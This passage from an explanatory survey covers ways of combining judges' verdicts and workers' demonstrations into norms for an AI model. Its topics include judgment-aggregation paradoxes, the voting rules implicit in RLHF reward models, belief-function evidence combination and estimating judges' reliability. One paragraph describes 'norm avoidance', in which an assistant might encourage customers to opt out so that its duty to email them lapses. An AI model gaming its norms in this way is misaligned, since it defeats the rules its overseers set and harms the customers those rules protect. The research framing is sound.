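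Suppose one judge accepts vouchers worth £1 to £6, another £2 to £3, and a third £4 to £5. A majority vote on each amount permits £2.50 and £4.50 but, oddly, forbids £3.50, which lies between them. Miller's endpoint rules avoid such gaps by combining the lower and upper limits separately. The group's lower limit is the p-th lowest of the individual lower limits, and its upper limit is the q-th highest of the individual upper limits. With p and q both at 1, the group permits £1 to £6. With both at 2, it uses the median limits and permits £2 to £5. The range is never empty if p + q is at most one more than the number of judges.

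Miller proves that only these rules meet four conditions: everyone counts equally, the group's range never shrinks when individuals become more tolerant, small changes in individual ranges have small effects, and only the order of the options matters, not the distances between them.

An endpoint rule can permit something that everybody forbids. If one judge accepts only £1 to £2 and another only £5 to £6, the most tolerant rule permits £3. Miller regards this as an advantage, because the judges reject £3 for opposite reasons. In a defamation case, jurors might agree that a statement harms someone's reputation, some because it makes the person seem too liberal and others because it makes the person seem too conservative. If such verdicts were counted together, every possible statement could be defamatory. Miller's argument works for amounts and for the political slant of a language model's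 answers, which Miller suggests as an application, but not for the duties to tell and to refund, which do not lie on a single scale.

### Majorities that contradict each other

The judges' views on those two duties produce a problem that no choice of threshold fully solves.

| Judges | Is telling required? | Is refunding required? | Are both required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | yes | yes | yes |
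| Three judges | yes | no | no |
| Three judges | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 6 to 3 | yes, 6 to 3 | no, 6 to 3 |

Each judge's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. If the developers instead have the judges vote on the five complete acts, majorities forbid refunding silently, keeping the money, and telling the customer but leaving them to claim a refund. The only acts left involve both telling the customer and refunding them, so the assistant must do both, although six of the nine judges deny that both are required.

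Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) retells the standard example, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The court would hold the defendant liable if it voted on each reason separately, but not if it voted on the verdict.

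List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. It places three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are rational.
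- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap views with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the individual answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The group's own views must also be consistent, include everything that follows from them, and be complete, so that the group accepts each proposition or its negation. No rule meets all these demands.

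The shop case proves this for nine judges. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. Three propositions have exactly six supporters each: telling is required, refunding is required, and the two are not both required. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that both acts are required. That implies that telling is required, which the rule has rejected. The general proof constructs a similar case for any odd number of people and uses an even split for any even number.

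Related results exist in modal logic, which deals with claims about necessity and includes deontic logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) considers claims that stack modal operators, as in "it is required that it be required", and finds conditions under which one individual always determines the group's view. Few developers will ask their judges about stacked duties, so List and Pettit's simpler case matters more in practice. Slavkovik points out that aggregation is still possible despite such results, with many imperfect rules to choose from.

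### Ways out of the contradiction

One option is to vote on the premises and derive the rest. In the shop case, the group finds that telling and refunding are each required, so it concludes that doing both is required. This gives up systematicity, because the votes on "both" no longer count.

List and Pettit give an example in which the result looks much worse. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Two of the three accept each premise, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Voting on each premise separately would still require the sacrifice. The argument for this method is that it gives the group reasons it can state and apply consistently to later decisions. But people may also disagree about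 which claims are the premises.

The group can instead vote on the conclusion. The judges vote 6 to 3 that the two duties do not both exist, and all nine agree that at least one does. The group then believes in exactly one duty but cannot say which. That is enough for a court that needs only a verdict, but an assistant that has to act needs to know which duty exists.

Another method is to choose the consistent set of views that is closest to the judges' own. Each answer on which a judge differs from the set counts as one point, and the table shows the total for all nine judges.

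| Possible group view | Disagreements over the two duties | Disagreements if "both" is a third question |
|---|---|---|
| Both are required | 6 | 12 |
| Only telling is required | 9 | 12 |
| Only refunding is required | 9 | 12 |
| Neither is required | 12 | 15 |

With two questions, the method requires both acts. Adding the third question, whose answer follows from the other two, produces a three-way tie. Whoever writes the list of questions can therefore change the result without changing anybody's opinion.

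A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it votes on k propositions and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, its views are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. For the shop's three questions, a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least seven. Each majority has only six, so the group reaches no view on any of the questions and the assistant needs a default.

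List and Pettit's remaining practical options are to let someone with authority decide or to bring people's views closer together. Majority verdicts are consistent when an odd number of judges can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The judges in the shop case can't line up this way. If the three who require only telling came to think that refunding was required too, they could, and the majority verdicts would be consistent.

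For the shop, voting on the duties is the most useful of these methods. The result also covers acts that nobody listed, and following it breaks no judge's rules, since all nine permit telling and refunding. The drawback is that when the email is down, the group's duty to tell rules out a silent refund, which three judges would have accepted.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

RLHF also implicitly settles disagreements between judges by a kind of vote. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

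Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score. At the scores that minimise the training loss, a small change to any one score no longer helps. For each response y this gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where z is a randomly drawn alternative and P(y beats z) is the share of judges who prefer y to z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and it always rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse. The underlying equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

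Suppose the nine judges compare three options: telling the customer and refunding, doing both and adding a voucher, and a silent refund. Six rank them in that order. One puts the voucher first, telling and refunding second and the silent refund last. Two put the voucher first, the silent refund second and telling and refunding last, because they think an email that offers nothing only annoys the customer. Telling and refunding then beats the voucher by 6 to 3 and the silent refund by 7 to 2, while the voucher beats the silent refund by 9 to 0. The average win rates are 72% for telling and refunding, 67% for the voucher and 11% for the silent refund. With the silent refund's reward fixed at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 2.18 for telling and refunding and 1.99 for the voucher, which gives the same order.

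The rewards reproduce each response's average win rate, but not the result of every comparison between two responses. For example, two-thirds of judges prefer telling and refunding to the voucher, but the rewards imply that only 55% do.

Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and then train on those labels. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Telling and refunding wins two contests, the voucher wins one and the silent refund wins none. The size of each majority does not affect the ranking, so a 5 to 4 result counts as much as a 9 to 0 result.

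The Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against most alternatives. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Defenders reply that a group should often choose a compromise that few people strongly dislike. In the idealised case, if every judge prefers one response to another, the Borda count never ranks the preferred response lower.

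Real reward models can lose even that guarantee. They compute all their scores from shared parameters, so raising one score may change many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. Training finds the best overall fit, which may mean misranking a pair on which everyone agrees in order to fit more of the other comparisons.

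### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores depend on which alternatives the judges see. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and each wording counts as a separate alternative. Suppose the developers add a second version of the silent refund. The judges rank both versions the same way against every other alternative, and half of them prefer each version.

| Response | Average win rate, three responses | Average win rate, silent refund in two wordings |
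|---|---|---|
| Tell and refund | 72% | 74% |
| Tell, refund, add a voucher | 67% | 78% |
| Refund silently (each wording) | 11% | 24% |

The voucher moves into first place because it beats every version of the silent refund by 9 to 0, while telling and refunding beats them only by 7 to 2. The best-fitting rewards also switch order, with about 2.16 for the voucher and 2.00 for telling and refunding. Training would now push the assistant towards vouchers, even though no judge has changed their mind. Under Copeland, telling and refunding stays first because it still wins every majority contest.

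Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and others, who proved that standard reward-model training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way and proposed a correction. The correction weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in crowded areas count for less. Giving each version of the silent refund half the weight of each other response restores the original order.

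The correction requires a measure of how similar two responses are. This measure must reflect the differences that judges care about, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two responses have the same status. For example, "We have refunded you" and "We will refund you if you ask" are worded similarly, but six of the nine judges would permit an email with the first and forbid one with the second.

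Some sets of preferences have no majority winner. If three equal groups rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing at random, in proportions that no other mixture would beat on average. In this case it picks each response a third of the time. Exact duplicates don't affect the lottery, but near-duplicates can. Random choice does little harm when several answers are acceptable. However, a maximal lottery uses only comparisons, so it may give a third of customers a response that most judges consider forbidden.

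### Combining what several principles permit

Developers can also combine principles, each of which permits some acts and forbids others. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that must choose between answering a patient's call and recharging its battery. Its principles are ranked, and only the highest-ranked ones that apply in a situation count. The robot may do anything that all of those principles permit, and it picks the most useful permitted act. It must answer an urgent call, but it must recharge if the call is minor and answering would leave too little power to get back to the charger. In other cases it may do either.

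The intersection of several principles contains only the acts that all of them permit. In a footnote, Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive alternative, the union, which contains every act that at least one principle permits. If the shop's developers treat the judges' three views as equally ranked principles, the intersection contains telling the customer and refunding them, with or without a voucher. The union also contains refunding the customer silently, and telling them but leaving them to claim the refund. Applied to people's verdicts, intersection lets a single person veto an act, while union forbids an act only if everyone votes to forbid it.

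An intersection can be empty, because sometimes no act satisfies every principle. This happens if one principle requires the shop to tell the customer and another forbids it to write to customers without their consent. Baum and colleagues reply that designers who need a system that never stops should choose equally ranked principles that always leave at least one option. That is feasible for a robot with two options, but much harder for an assistant that answers arbitrary requests. Baum and colleagues leave open what a system should do in a true moral dilemma.

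A union always leaves at least one option as long as one principle permits something. But it can fail when developers apply it to parts of an act. One of the shop's principles permits not telling the customer, and another permits not refunding the money. An assistant that combines these permissions could keep the money without telling the customer, which all three principles forbid. Developers can avoid this by applying the union only to complete courses of action.

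### Arguments among stakeholders

Votes and intersections leave out the reasons behind a verdict. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) reject a majority poll and propose a "moral council" inside the machine, with a software representative for each stakeholder. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) develop the proposal more fully in *The Jiminy Advisor*.

In their 2019 example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The representatives put forward these arguments:

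- The law requires a call to the police, because the behaviour is illegal.
- The parents hold that they should deal with bad behaviour themselves, so nobody should call the police.
- The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The child argues that medical use would not be illegal.

An observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the child's argument. The system then looks for sets of arguments that have no internal conflicts and answer every outside attack, and it finds two. Both include the observation. One also contains the law's argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's. A ranking of values decides between them. The example ranks legality first, so the home calls the police, although two of the three institutional stakeholders oppose it.

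This outcome therefore depends largely on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues take as given. It also depends on how the system compares sets of values, since the two sets tie under one of the methods they consider. They defend the approach on the grounds that the system can explain its decision by showing which arguments defeated which. The family could then see that legality outranked autonomy and challenge that choice.

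Arguments can also show that a verdict rests on a mistake. The three judges who see no need for an email might assume that the customer's bank will send a notification. An observation that this bank sends none would defeat their argument, but a vote would still count their three verdicts.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that reasoning of this kind often works poorly in large and uncertain environments, and that people frequently have to write the norms by hand. The thesis combines a learning agent with advisers that argue about whether each norm applies, and extracts some of their arguments from data automatically. It also identifies a new risk, norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around its norms, for example by creating the conditions that suspend them. If the shop's duty to email customers lapses when they opt out, an assistant might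 learn to encourage them to opt out.

### Protecting the judge who loses most

A majority can outvote the same minority on every question. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) propose two alternatives to majority voting. Both measure a person's dissatisfaction by the number of questions on which the result differs from their view. The maximin rule makes the most dissatisfied person as satisfied as possible, and the equity rule minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied people.

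Maximin and equity can conflict. In one example, two people answer six questions, and logical constraints leave few possible results. One result differs from the first person's views on one question and from the second person's on three. Another differs from each person's views on four. Maximin selects the first result, while equity selects the second, which is fairer only in the sense that it differs equally from both people's views.

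In the shop case, with telling and refunding as the two questions, maximin requires both acts, since no judge then disagrees with the result on more than one question. Equity ranks requiring both and requiring neither equally. If neither is required, the assistant may keep the money, which all nine judges forbid, so maximin is the safer of the two for statuses. Botan and colleagues recommend equity where envy matters, such as when a teacher chooses toys for a group of children, and accept that the children may end up with toys nobody likes.

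Maximin also has a serious weakness, because it ignores how many people hold each view. If eight judges require both telling and refunding and one requires neither, maximin drops one of the two duties. It would do the same if eight hundred judges required both. Supporters can answer that the rule is meant to protect small minorities. That answer is persuasive when the minority has a serious view and would be harmed by losing, but much less so when the lone judge was careless. Maximin also gives judges a reason to exaggerate.

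### Juries chosen by the designer

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the counting rule fairly simple and changes who votes. The system first learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. A designer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men with certain political affiliations. The system draws people who fit that description and predicts their votes. It repeats the draw many times and combines the results into a single verdict.

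They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design twelve-person juries for judging whether comments were toxic, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. Compared with the people who had labelled the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of labellers disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, and 37% of the time about the others.

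The system also predicted the chosen jurors' views substantially better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05 on the dataset's toxicity scale. The error is still sizeable, since one point separates "slightly toxic" from "not toxic". The jurors never see the comment, so a verdict in their name may not be one they would give.

A designer can also choose a jury to get a particular result. In the shop case, a jury that gave half its seats to people who require only a refund would no longer have a majority against silent refunds. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, but reply that ordinary training also favours some people's views without anyone openly choosing them. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones, much as parties in American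 courts can challenge the removal of a juror. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, which would show critics how much depends on a few seats. Publishing a jury's make-up makes bias easier to detect, but somebody outside the company still needs the power to change the jury.

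## Weighing demonstrations and verdicts by reliability

Developers can treat every demonstration and verdict as evidence about whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden, and give more weight to sources that are more likely to be right. This approach suits judges whose role, in Coyne's terms, is to provide evidence. A simple vote, by contrast, gives careful and careless judges the same influence and leaves out records of what people did.

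### Evidence that leaves the status partly open

Much of what people say and do narrows down an act's status without settling it. If someone says "you need not tell the customer", telling isn't required, but it could be optional or forbidden. If someone says "I don't know", all three statuses remain possible.

The theory of belief functions, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, can represent such evidence exactly. A learner divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among sets of statuses instead of single statuses. The sets are as follows, with R for required, O for optional and F for forbidden.

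| Evidence | Set that receives the mass |
|---|---|
| "You must do it" | {R} |
| "You must not do it" | {F} |
| "You need not do it" | {O, F} |
| Someone does it and nobody objects | {R, O} |
| "I don't know" | {R, O, F} |

If a source has a reliability of 0.8, its statement puts 0.8 on the matching set and the other 0.2 on {R, O, F}. The 0.2 is the chance that the statement carries no information, which would leave any status possible, so it does not count against the statement.

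Two totals summarise the evidence for a set of statuses A:

- **Belief** is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A. It measures the evidence that supports A.
- **Plausibility** is the total mass on sets that share at least one status with A. It measures the evidence that does not contradict A, and equals 1 minus the belief in everything outside A.

A single "you must not" verdict with reliability 0.8 gives "forbidden" a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. It gives "permitted" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

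In the doctoral thesis *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) argues that neither of the usual kinds of statistics suits this problem. Counting statements equates what people say with what they believe, although people sometimes lie. Bayesian methods need a starting probability for each belief a person might hold, and nobody has such figures. Ordinary probability also turns a one-third chance that someone considers shoes required into a two-thirds chance that they don't, even without any evidence that they don't. A Bayesian could answer that the reliability figures are guesses too.

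### Combining two speakers

Dempster's rule combines two sources. The learner multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and gives the product to the statuses that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The learner discards the total conflict K and scales up the rest:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K).

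In the main example of *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, a visitor to an island wants to know whether its people must wear shoes in public. Her friend Mary whispers in the library that she doesn't have to, and the visitor gives this a reliability of 0.9. A barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts "put on your shoes!", and the visitor gives this only 0.3.

| | Barista: {R}, 0.3 | Barista: {R, O, F}, 0.7 |
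|---|---|---|
| **Mary: {O, F}, 0.9** | conflict, 0.27 | {O, F}, 0.63 |
| **Mary: {R, O, F}, 0.1** | {R}, 0.03 | {R, O, F}, 0.07 |

Dividing by 0.73 leaves 0.863 on "need not", 0.041 on "required" and 0.096 uncommitted. "Need not" therefore has a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959. The visitor still can't tell whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so "optional" on its own has a belief of 0.

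### Six conditions and a threshold

The paper sets six conditions for learning a group's norms from what its members say:

1. Agreement strengthens a conclusion and disagreement weakens it.
2. The order in which the learner combines statements makes no difference.
3. Neither does the way the learner groups them, so it can add each new statement to a running result.
4. Considering the same statement twice has no further effect.
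5. No speaker's view disappears completely.
6. The learner never believes two inconsistent statuses.

Dempster's rule satisfies the first three. To satisfy the fourth, the learner tracks which statements each result already includes. The fifth fails if the learner trusts someone completely. If Mary's reliability were 1, all of the barista's mass on "required" would conflict with hers and vanish. The learner must therefore leave some doubt about every source by putting a little mass on {R, O, F}.

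This doubt also prevents a kind of absurd result that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1984. Suppose one judge puts 0.99 on "required" and 0.01 on "optional", while another puts 0.99 on "forbidden" and 0.01 on "optional". "Optional" is the only verdict to which both give any weight, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both judges thought it very unlikely. If the learner first sets aside 0.1 of each judge's mass as doubt, "optional" gets only about 1%, and "required" and "forbidden" get about 47% each.

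For the sixth condition, the learner accepts a conclusion only if the mean of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. In the shoes example, the mean for "need not" is 0.911, so the visitor accepts that conclusion. The paper calls 0.9 arbitrary but proves that any threshold above one half rules out inconsistent conclusions about an act.

To prove this, suppose the learner accepts two sets A and B that have no status in common. The belief and plausibility of A then add up to more than 1. Since the plausibility of A is 1 minus the belief in everything outside A, the belief in A is greater than the belief in everything outside it. B lies outside A, so the belief in A is greater than the belief in B. By the same argument with A and B exchanged, the belief in B is greater than the belief in A, which is impossible.

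This guarantee covers only one act at a time. If the developers ask the nine judges about telling, refunding and doing both as separate questions, the learner can still accept that each act is required but that doing both is not, just as a majority vote did. The paper does not carry statuses over from one act to another, because real groups are not always consistent. Its example is a population that forbids harming people but not war.

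Averaging belief and plausibility also means that one judge can be enough to reach the 0.9 threshold. An unopposed judge with a reliability of 0.8 gives a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, which average 0.9. A developer who wants stronger evidence can require a belief of 0.9, which takes two such judges.

### Adding demonstrations to verdicts

Because mass can be assigned to sets, demonstrations and verdicts fit into the same calculation. Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. The watching child can conclude that throwing shells is permitted, but not whether it is required or optional, so the mass is assigned to {R, O}.

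The demonstration in which the worker kept the customer's money is similar but weaker evidence, because keeping it may have been a slip. Suppose the developers give this demonstration a reliability of 0.3 and each judge who says that keeping the money is forbidden a reliability of 0.8.

| Evidence about keeping the money | Belief in "forbidden" | Plausibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
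| One demonstration, one judge | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.829 |
| One demonstration, two judges | 0.944 | 0.983 | 0.963 |

The learner would have accepted from the first judge alone that keeping the money is forbidden, but because of the demonstration it needs a second judge.

Adding up demonstrations can also give the wrong answer. If 41 workers had kept the money, their records would outweigh the unanimous verdicts of the nine judges. The calculation treats each theft as separate evidence that theft is permitted, so a common wrong looks acceptable unless the developers give such records a very low reliability. To choose that figure, the developers again need an estimate of the slip rate.

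Records of people who leave an act undone also count, because they put mass on {O, F}. Six of the ten workers told the customer about the charge and four did not. At 0.3 each, their records give a belief of 0.67 that telling is optional. Records of workers who tell the customer can't create any belief that telling is required, however many there are, because their behaviour fits "optional" equally well, so evidence for a duty has to come from verdicts. Six judges consider telling required and three consider it optional. Adding their verdicts to the workers' records, at 0.8 each, gives a belief of 0.968 in "required".

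### One fact or many opinions

Dempster's rule can turn a divided group into a nearly certain conclusion. If six judges forbid a silent refund and three permit it, their verdicts, at 0.8 each, give a belief of 0.992 in "forbidden". The result depends on the margin between the two sides. Each extra verdict multiplies the odds by about five, so a margin of three gives odds of about 125 to 1 whether the split is 6 to 3 or 60 to 57.

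That makes sense if the judges are independent witnesses to one fact, such as whether the law requires a refund. But it is badly misleading as a description of what customers think, because a community that splits 60 to 57 has no settled view. The theory reaches its conclusion by assuming that the group believes whatever each member believes. When two sincere members disagree, the group's beliefs then contradict each other, and the calculation can resolve this only by treating one of the members as unreliable.

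When opposing groups of statements are equally strong, the learner reaches no conclusion. Olson and Forbus give an example with five statements about eating on a bus, each with a reliability of 0.9. Two make it optional, two forbid it and one requires it. The learner's belief is about 0.47 for both "optional" and "forbidden", far below the threshold.

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, also use belief and plausibility, but average the evidence instead of multiplying it. They collected norms from online workers in two experiments. In the first, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path. Each person was asked either what people are allowed to do there, what they are not allowed to do, or what they are supposed to do, and had 60 seconds per picture to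 type answers. In the second, 360 people judged 14 actions per picture, seven that people in the first experiment had often named for that scene and seven from other scenes.

Few people mention everything they would accept. When asked what is allowed in a library, 84% of people named reading but only 32% named being quiet. Yet people said yes 99% of the time when the researchers asked directly about the seven actions named most often. The answers also depended strongly on the scene. On average, people accepted 97% of a scene's own actions and 66% of those borrowed from other scenes.

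The researchers' program stores an interval from belief to plausibility for each norm. With each new person's answers, it takes a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence. The interval's centre moves towards the share of people who say yes, and it narrows as answers accumulate. On a 6 to 3 split, the interval would settle near two-thirds, which is the better answer for an opinion poll. The program can give sources different weights, but these tests weighted all participants equally.

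A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, examines a learner that is unsure where it is. In their data, 42% of people thought talking was permitted in a library, and everyone thought it was permitted in a boardroom. A simulated learner that always knew its location ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library. Another was unsure of its location near the boardroom door and counted some boardroom observations towards the library. Its interval, 0.57 to 0.78, was narrower but excluded the true figure of 0.42. Developers could make the same mistake by pooling verdicts about double charges with verdicts about late parcels.

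### Estimating judges' error rates from agreement

The calculations so far took each source's reliability as given. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They studied errors in patient records, but the method also works for verdicts. It alternates between estimating the right answers from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from the current answers.

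Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each say whether 100 acts are permitted or forbidden. They all agree on 47 acts. Anna disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Carla on 21. For simplicity, assume that permitted and forbidden acts are equally common and that each judge mistakes permitted acts for forbidden ones as often as the reverse.

1. Start by treating the majority as right. Anna's error rate is then 11%, and Ben's and Carla's are 21%.
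2. Use these rates to reconsider the 11 acts on which Anna stood alone. If she is right, the other two are both wrong, which has a weight of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. If she is wrong and they are right, the weight is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. She therefore has a 36% chance of being right on each of these acts.
3. Do the same for the other acts, recalculate the error rates using these chances, and repeat until the figures settle.

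The estimated error rates settle at 5% for Anna and 30% for each of the others. At those rates, Anna has a 78% chance of being right when the others all disagree with her, so the method adopts her verdict over the majority's on all 11 acts. The full method also estimates how common each status is and gives each judge a separate rate for every kind of mistake, so it can identify a lenient judge who often permits forbidden acts but rarely forbids permitted ones.

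All of this assumes that every act has one right answer and that judges' mistakes are independent. If judges hold different views, the method treats a minority view as error. Suppose 30 of the 100 acts concern whether the customer hears about a mistake, and the judges who see an email as a courtesy dissent on exactly those 30. Their estimated error rate would be about 30%, and their verdicts would count for less on the other 70 acts too, where they may be as careful as anyone. If every act concerned the email, their estimated error rate could approach 100%, and the method would then treat their "permitted" as strong evidence of "forbidden". Dempster's rule never reverses a verdict, because an unreliable source only loses weight.

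Developers can check which subjects a judge's disagreements are about before discounting that judge. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered across subjects, while a different view produces disagreements on one subject. Clustered disagreements may still come from a misunderstanding, so the developers need to ask the judge for reasons.

### Estimating demonstrators' skill from behaviour

Demonstrators are harder to compare than judges because they often face different situations, and several acts may be equally good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, handle this by estimating the best policy and each person's skill together. They assume that a demonstrator chooses an act with probability

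ρ × π(act) + (1 − ρ)/n,

where π is the best policy, n is the number of possible acts and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation, from 0 to 1. A demonstrator with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 chooses at random. If the best policy in the shop is always to tell the customer and refund the charge, a worker with ρ = 0.75 does so 80% of the time and does each of the other four acts 5% of the time.

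The program chooses the policy and the expertise levels that make the records most probable. It can learn that one worker is good with billing errors and another with angry customers, so the combined policy can be better than the best demonstrator. In tests on robot control, simulated grids and chess, the method did better than its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. Those tasks had a known measure of success, but the shop has none for deciding whether silence was a lack of skill or a reasonable choice.

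The records can also have more than one explanation. The program may settle on the wrong policy and compensate by lowering its estimates of everybody's expertise. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it can recover the right policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and certain further conditions hold. The model also spreads mistakes evenly over all acts, so if most workers skip the email when they are busy, the program may treat skipping it as part of the best policy.

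*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) separates bias from imprecision. A biased demonstrator pursues a somewhat wrong aim, and an imprecise one pursues the right aim carelessly. The probability that a person chooses an act is roughly proportional to e^(β(r + ε)), where r is the act's true reward, ε is the person's bias and β is their precision.

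Suppose telling the customer and giving a refund is worth 2, and a silent refund is worth 1. If these are the only options, an unbiased worker with a precision of 3 tells the customer 95% of the time. A careless worker with a precision of 0.2 does so 55% of the time. A precise worker who wrongly values the silent refund at 3 tells the customer only 5% of the time. Retraining might help this last worker, while the careless one may just need more time.

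The distinction is useful, but behaviour alone can't establish which aim is right. If the shared reward of an act goes up and everyone's bias goes down by the same amount, every prediction stays the same. The records show how workers' aims differ, but someone still has to decide which aims count as biased. A worker who consistently makes silent refunds on principle may look biased for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method rates an honest minority as unreliable.

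### Where the reliability figures come from

The 2021 program by Olson and Forbus answered all 47 test questions about statuses correctly, which shows that it could read the sentences and keep track of the evidence. But it gave every statement a reliability of 0.9, so the test did not show whether it could tell good sources from bad ones.

*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* suggests that listeners judge how reliable a speaker is by imagining themselves in the speaker's position. The visitor asks how often she would say what she really thought if her own boss had just scolded her, and applies that figure to the barista. An AI system has no such experience, which the paper calls a serious "cold start problem". The paper suggests that systems with needs and desires like ours might overcome this problem, but leaves the question open.

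This kind of reliability measures only sincerity. That is enough for learning what someone believes, but a sincere judge can still be wrong about whether the shop must send an email. To learn the act's true status, the developers also need to know how often the judge is right. As with exemplars, they could check this on undisputed cases. Olson accepts that this kind of learner would adopt the belief that murder is acceptable if the population held it, and proposes moral axioms to guard against this.

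Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent. Two judges who agree, each with a reliability of 0.8, give a belief of 0.96. If both repeat the same company memo, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the belief should be no higher than 0.8. The condition against counting a statement twice doesn't help, because the learner has received two separate statements.

One person can exploit the same weakness by repeating a claim on separate occasions. A speaker with a reliability of only 0.3 reaches the 0.9 threshold after five unopposed statements. Olson suggests counting only each person's most recent statement. Olson also warns that the method risks prejudice because it attributes the conclusion to every member of the group, including those who have said nothing. The method could avoid this by drawing conclusions only about people who have spoken.

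### When people change their minds

Ignoring the order of statements makes sense when they come from different people, but not when one person changes their mind. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a patient, Karli, who tells an AI assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she permits it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later she requires it to share her health conditions with her children. Her later statements add exceptions to her first instruction, so weighing the three against each other would be a mistake.

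Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) had already developed a logic for such exceptions in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. The 2026 version can also describe particular people and objects. If no statement covers an act, the default is "forbidden" for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information and "permitted" for ordinary ones such as walking. When a prohibition and a permission both apply to an act, the result depends on which covers more and sometimes on which came later.

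| Acts the prohibition covers | If the prohibition came first | If the permission came first |
|---|---|---|
| The same acts as the permission, or those and more | permitted | forbidden |
| Only some of the acts the permission covers | forbidden | forbidden |
| Some of those acts, and others besides | forbidden | forbidden |

For example, the shop's owner might tell the assistant to make no refunds, and later allow it to refund double charges. The permission is narrower and came later, so the assistant may refund them. If the owner then says "no refunds this week", the new prohibition cancels the permission for that week.

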